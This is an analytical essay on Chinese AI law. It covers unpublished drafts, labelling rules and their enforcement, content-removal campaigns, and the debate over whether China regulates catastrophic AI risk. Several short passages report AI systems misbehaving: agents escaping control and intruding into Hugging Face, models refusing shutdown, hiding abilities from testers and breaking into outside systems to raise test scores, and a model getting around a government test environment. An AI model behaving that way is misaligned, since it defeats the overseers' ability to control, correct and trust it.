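No official draft of a general AI law appears to have been made public by late 2026. The law firm Ashurst reported in 2023 that the State Council had said a draft would go to the legislature that year. The China Project expected a first draft in late 2024. Neither forecast came true. Changhao wrote in the NPC Observer newsletter *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* that the legislature's committee reports for 2025 contained no meaningful update.

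In May 2026 the legislature's annual plan listed AI among the subjects on which the responsible bodies should speed up research and drafting, with review "as appropriate", according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). On 3 November an NDRC official promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's report on the announcement, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted that China still had no unified national AI law. Officials may be circulating a draft internally, but they have not published one that foreign readers could translate.

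Two developments in November could be mistaken for China's promised domestic AI law. On 6 November the legislature ratified an international agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The next day Zhejiang University released version 2.0 of its own "expert suggestion draft" of an AI law, as 杨 reported in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (2026). The draft covers AI agents that act for their users, including who bears the consequences when an agent orders the wrong takeaway meal.

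### Three later cases

Three cases from after the 2023 interview show how differently draft rules can turn out. In December 2023 the agency that licenses video games published a draft that would have required limits on players' spending and banned rewards for logging in every day. Within a day of the resulting uproar, the agency promised to study the objections. In January the draft disappeared from its website. The rules never took effect, so reporting them as law would have been wrong.

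In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with their users. Nobody had to obey the draft yet, but in this case it was a reliable sign that binding rules were coming, and a final text followed in 2026.

Coverage of China's "influencer law" involved a different mistake. In October 2025, news sites and social media accounts around the world announced a new law requiring influencers to have a degree before they could talk about medicine, law, finance or education. The rule actually dated from June 2022, when the broadcasting regulator and the culture ministry issued a code of conduct for livestreamers. It called for relevant professional qualifications, which need not mean a degree. To catch this error, a reporter would have had to check who issued the text and when, since checking for the word "draft" would not have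 revealed it.

### When a draft matters before it is law

Dismissing a rule because it is only a draft can be a mistake. On the day the gaming rules appeared, shares in Tencent, China's largest games company, fell by about 12%, and shares in its rival NetEase lost about a quarter of their value. An investor who correctly saw that the text had no legal force, and so ignored it, would still have lost a lot of money. The investors who sold may also have known that the rules were only a draft. They had learned that an important regulator wanted people to spend less on games, and they could not know that it would back down.

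Another reason for companies to take drafts seriously is that they can still influence them. The comment period on the generative AI rules lasted a month. If Sun and Zeng are right about the influence of Baidu and the others, a company that waited for the binding text missed its best chance to get the accuracy guarantee removed.

A proposal can come with duties that apply at once. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, anyone who exports the listed technologies has to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). An exporter who read only that the controls were proposed could break this requirement without knowing it, so an accurate report would have to explain both the proposed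 controls and the registration duty.

Daum's objection to reporting drafts as settled law is consistent with his general view that people should read Chinese legal texts because they show what the Party intends. A draft can show that as well as a law can. In 2023, he told Kuo that the AI draft was important and would "tell us a lot" about the problems China saw in generative AI. Whether a company must do something today depends on the text's legal status, but an official draft is good evidence of what officials would like to make companies do, even if it binds nobody.

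The April draft of the generative AI rules was a good guide to what worried regulators, but it did not reliably show how much they would finally ask of companies. Most of its subjects remained in the July version. Providers were still responsible for what their systems produced, content still had to uphold "core socialist values", and companies still had to label generated images and video. The strictest demands changed, including the accuracy guarantee, the fines and the requirement that every public service file its algorithm.

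## What Chinese AI rules show about enforcement, safety and an AI race

The text of the Interim Measures does not show how strictly officials apply them. In his 2023 interview with Kuo for The China Project, Daum said China tries to leave new industries room to develop, so its laws in emerging fields are often "aspirational with just a lot of principles laid out". He made an exception for speech, which China regulated long before the internet, and said breaking those rules has "very real consequences".

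In Daum's account, officials act when content causes a disturbance rather than pursuing every forbidden sentence. His example was rules from 2013 that extended "picking quarrels", an offence originally aimed at trouble in the street, to posts on the internet. The rules applied if a post embarrassed the country abroad, harmed social stability or seriously disrupted public order. The threat of enforcement also discourages people from sharing harmless material. Daum compared it to a shotgun kept ready, which "keeps the activity down, but it doesn't totally stifle it".

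The draft was stricter on paper than Daum's description suggests. Article 4, quoted in Irene Zhang's ChinaTalk article *China's New AI Regulations* (2023), banned violent, obscene and fake content whether or not it caused trouble, and listed disruption of the economic or social order as a further ground for a ban. Daum's description probably fits how the state chooses whom to punish better than what platforms have to take down.

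### What a label can achieve

Rules for labeling AI content are easy to write and hard to enforce. Daum pointed out that Chinese regulators ask for both a visible label, which warns the audience that a machine made the picture or text, and a technical mark that most users never see. Officials can use the hidden mark to trace content to the tool that produced it. He compared the general approach to surveillance cameras in public places, which nobody watches all the time but which provide a record to consult when someone reports a problem.

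Daum also saw how the labeling requirement could fail. He wondered whether, if Schaefer copied text from a chatbot without its label and Daum reposted it, he would be liable for removing a tag he had never seen. He thought the requirement at least made clear that people should be open about using AI, but called it "only a first step" against misinformation.

Four agencies, led by the CAC, have since made the duty much more detailed. Their *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which AGORA carries in China Law Translate's English version, took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory technical standard. Every piece of AI content must carry the hidden mark, but the visible label is compulsory only where the public might be confused. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. *Labelling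 AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study by the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), followed the results of the measures for nearly ten months.

Companies use this exemption commercially. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina puts watermarks on what free users make but not on what paying customers make. Ordinary copying or editing can strip the hidden marks from a file, and platforms then have to guess whether AI was used. In tests that OCPL cites, commercial detectors identified 91% of wholly artificial images but only 55% of real images with AI edits. The study still found many obviously artificial videos without labels on WeChat and the social network Rednote in June 2026. Platforms also mistake human work for AI output, and some digital artists now stream themselves at work to prove that they are human.

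A CAC official gave a more positive account, which Geopolitechs summarised in *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The official said that platforms had complied quickly and that disinformation had noticeably less room to spread, though this is weak evidence because the agency was praising its own rules. The official also said that the agencies had chosen not to make detection mandatory, partly to keep costs down. OCPL describes detection as a duty, but notes that no standard in force sets how accurate it must be. On either account, a platform can miss much unlabelled content without clearly breaking a rule. OCPL concludes that regulators mainly try to keep violations within a tolerable range and use periodic campaigns as a deterrent.

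### Light paperwork and mass removals

Foreign reporters have sometimes overestimated how much information Chinese rules require from companies. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, companies had to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the CAC, which published summaries of 30 of them that August. Bloomberg, the BBC and CNBC speculated that companies might have had to hand over source code or business secrets. CSET called this assumption unwarranted, citing a review of the filing website, where many of the important fields were optional, multiple-choice or limited to 500 characters. The government could demand more under its National Security Law, but the filing system did not seem designed for that.

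CSET suggested that broad rules serve other purposes. They let the government tell companies what it cares about, and companies may then change their behaviour before anyone is punished. Vague wording also lets regulators choose when to act. A draft of the EU's AI Act similarly required the data behind high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which is about as unworkable as the guarantee of accuracy that Daum criticised in the Chinese draft. Daum told Kuo in The China Project's 2022 interview that he often thinks a Chinese rule is crazy, then looks up the American one and finds that it is the same.

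The finding about short forms applies to the 2022 filing, not to chatbots. Generative AI services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Lawyers cited in Angela Zhang's 2024 paper, *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, say this assessment takes considerable time and requires detailed information. OCPL reports that every AI service for the public must complete a filing before launch. If so, the narrower wording of the final Interim Measures has made less difference in practice than it seems to on paper.

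Angela Zhang, a law professor, describes a government that controls information strictly but is lenient towards the AI industry. It makes policy for AI companies, invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to hold them back. American limits on chip exports and a weak economy have made it even less willing to restrain them. It acted quickly to control speech. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and the financial company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, and Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the Interim Measures took effect. But Zhang thinks the Measures offer the Chinese public little protection and mostly signal that the government wants the industry to grow.

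Daum is more inclined to believe the stated protective aims. In 2022 he told Kuo that the Party will rein in anything that threatens it, but that China's privacy rules, including limits on facial recognition, are also meant to protect privacy, as they claim. Like the social credit rules, these rules mainly protect people from companies, not the government. His remarks do not directly contradict Zhang's criticism, because he was talking about data protection in general and she was judging the Interim Measures and some local AI laws.

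The enforcement figures for 2025 and 2026 fit Zhang's account of regulators who are strict about information. A CAC campaign in 2025 removed 960,000 items in two months, and a much larger one began in April 2026. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong China News Agency, says that in the first phase officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, 6 million items and 26,000 accounts, and took down nine open-source datasets. The second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and harm to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported on 2 September that officials had dealt with more than 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps in that phase.

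These are the regulator's own totals, and they do not show how much similar content remained online. People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, according to OCPL, so even millions of removals could leave most violations untouched. The totals do not separate political speech from fraud or pornography. But they do show that Chinese officials enforce some AI rules on a large scale, so it would be wrong to dismiss all of these rules as aspirational.

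### Has censorship held Chinese AI back?

In an April 2023 article, Irene Zhang wrote that the Party's preference for control over innovation might slow the development of large language models and leave China "a pace behind the West in the AI race".

Schaefer was also pessimistic about the draft. She told Kuo that Chinese companies could not follow its restrictions on training data and still compete with foreign ones. She expected them to turn to narrow business uses, such as a carmaker training a model on its own customer records. Daum, playing devil's advocate, predicted that AI content would keep appearing all over Chinese social media because people wanted it.

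Daum's prediction has held up. Xinhua's report on the 2026 campaign names four widely available chatbots that had tightened their content review: ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot. Schaefer's expectation depended on the draft's terms, and regulators dropped the strictest ones.

As for the forecast about the West, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) acknowledge in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that American companies still have the most capable models. But this is poor evidence that censorship has held Chinese AI back. China was already behind when the forecast appeared. Daum recalled that many people had assumed Chinese AI was more advanced until ChatGPT "wowed people". Chinese developers have also had trouble getting advanced chips, and Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe an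 industry still working around a shortage of computing power. The effect of censorship is hard to separate from the effect of the chip shortage.

Chinese companies have done better at getting others to use their models. Wong and Fedasiuk describe the rapid spread of cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents. American models had proved less useful for the work because their makers restricted them more tightly. So Chinese censorship rules did not stop a Chinese company from producing a model that foreigners found useful.

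Daum commented on the race only in an aside. He told Kuo, "I don't like the idea of a race," and doubted whether it even made sense to call a country "ahead" in AI. He did not explain why, but one possible reason may be that the leader depends on the measure. In 2026 the United States has the most capable models, while Chinese models have spread quickly among people who want cheap models they can adapt.

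The idea of a race also affects American law. In 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI security a few hours before the ceremony. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Two weeks later he signed a weaker version, which created a voluntary programme under which the government tests powerful new models 30 days before release, instead of the 90 days originally planned. The think tank adds that opponents of regulation constantly invoke competition with China.

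This argument, like the censorship forecast, depends on the assumption that rules slow down the country that adopts them. Chinese companies have produced competitive models under a growing body of rules since 2023, which is some evidence against that assumption. But if Angela Zhang is right that Beijing treats the industry leniently, we can learn little from this about how much strict safety rules would slow a country down.

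### Does China already have the safety rules?

Other writers present China as ahead on AI regulation. Madeline Carr's *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (2026) responds to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, who wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by regulation and eventually agreements with China. Carr objects that this treats China as the last country to join a system that America and its allies have yet to build. She points out that China already has extensive rules on assessment, filing, technical standards and government oversight. These differ from Amodei's evaluators, she accepts, but she argues that they "perform some of the same functions".

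Much of Carr's case is correct. Companies do have to obey the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. But for the most serious dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and humans losing control of AI, she relies on the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, which is not binding. She calls it "Beijing's latest set of measures", but a standards committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview carried by a Chinese-language news site, the law professor Wen Yuheng also said that the framework was not mandatory. He added that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, so it may have some practical force.

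Carr also misuses a quotation. She writes that the Carnegie Endowment described the framework as China's attempt to "advance frontier safety without the need for heavy-handed regulatory interventions". Those words come from a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis of the framework's previous version. They were part of a warning that China would need a highly effective system of safety evaluations to achieve this, while the science of measuring AI safety was still immature.

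The table sorts the rules by the harm they address, which makes the gap easier to see. It uses the five concerns Daum found in the 2023 draft and adds catastrophic risk, which he did not list. He was describing only that draft, so the omission does not show that he thinks China ignores catastrophic risk. Daum did not make the comparison with later rules.

| Harm | Binding rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
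| Forbidden content | Output must uphold "core socialist values"; providers answer for it | Millions of removals; chatbot apps taken out of the app store |
| Discrimination | Limits on price discrimination by algorithms; anti-discrimination duties for generative AI | Not a stated target of the latest campaign |
| Intellectual property | Providers may not infringe others' rights, but it is unsettled whether training does | Not a stated target of the latest campaign |
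| Misinformation | Visible labels and hidden marks | A stated target, though many unlabelled videos remain |
| Privacy | Consent or another lawful basis for using personal information | The latest campaign targets impersonation, not data collection |
| Catastrophic risk and loss of control | No specific duty apparent | None apparent |

Some rules fall outside all six rows. For example, the rules on recommendation algorithms protect delivery workers whose schedules are set by computer (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

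The last row needs some caution. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, lists the subjects of China's AI measures as recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, labelling, ethics and human-like AI services. Catastrophic risk is not on the list, but one of those measures could contain a relevant clause, as could the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. Werner (2024), in *An Analysis of China's Growing Influence in AI Regulation*, a company blog post updated in February 2026, says the amended law covers algorithmic risks, model misuse and "systemic harms". That description is too vague to show that developers must test their models for loss of control.

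The guidance is much more explicit. In the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee, known as TC260, warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and may develop beyond what humans can predict or control. It reports that some models have refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers or broken into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk, which suggests the committee does not think China has such norms yet.

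The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 come closer to practical requirements. The Straits Times reports that they "require" developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that they list "operational loss of control" as a risk. But guidelines are not necessarily binding, and the newspaper's use of "require" does not establish that these are. Chinese models pose this danger as well as American ones. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

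Wong and Fedasiuk argue nearly the opposite of Carr. They say Beijing has so far viewed AI safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". They note, for example, that a safety benchmark from a think tank under the industry ministry tests how models handle "sensitive politics" such as territorial claims. They want the United States to help write international rules because they fear that Chinese standards will otherwise spread and put American companies at a disadvantage.

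Their description fits the binding rules and the removal campaigns fairly well. It fits the guidance less well, especially the framework that came out four months after their article, in which TC260 discusses at some length the problem of models deceiving their testers. Chinese officials evidently worry about loss of control as well as political content, but so far they appear to have imposed detailed duties and enforced them on a large scale only for political content.

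California, Illinois and New York have passed laws that require leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). Carr is right that China has national rules on filing and labelling that go further than American ones, but those three states impose clearer legal duties than China does concerning the dangers that worry Amodei.

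Daum's 2022 comments on learning from China are compatible with part of Carr's argument. He thought the United States had let technology companies push the limits and had been "going through it blind", while China had been much more proactive on privacy and algorithms. Like Carr, he did not recommend copying Chinese law. He wanted Americans to study it, decide whether they agreed and, if not, work out why and design something better. He gave the example of fake news, which some Americans propose to fight with censorship or penalties for people who spread it. He pointed out that China has tried both and still has fake news.
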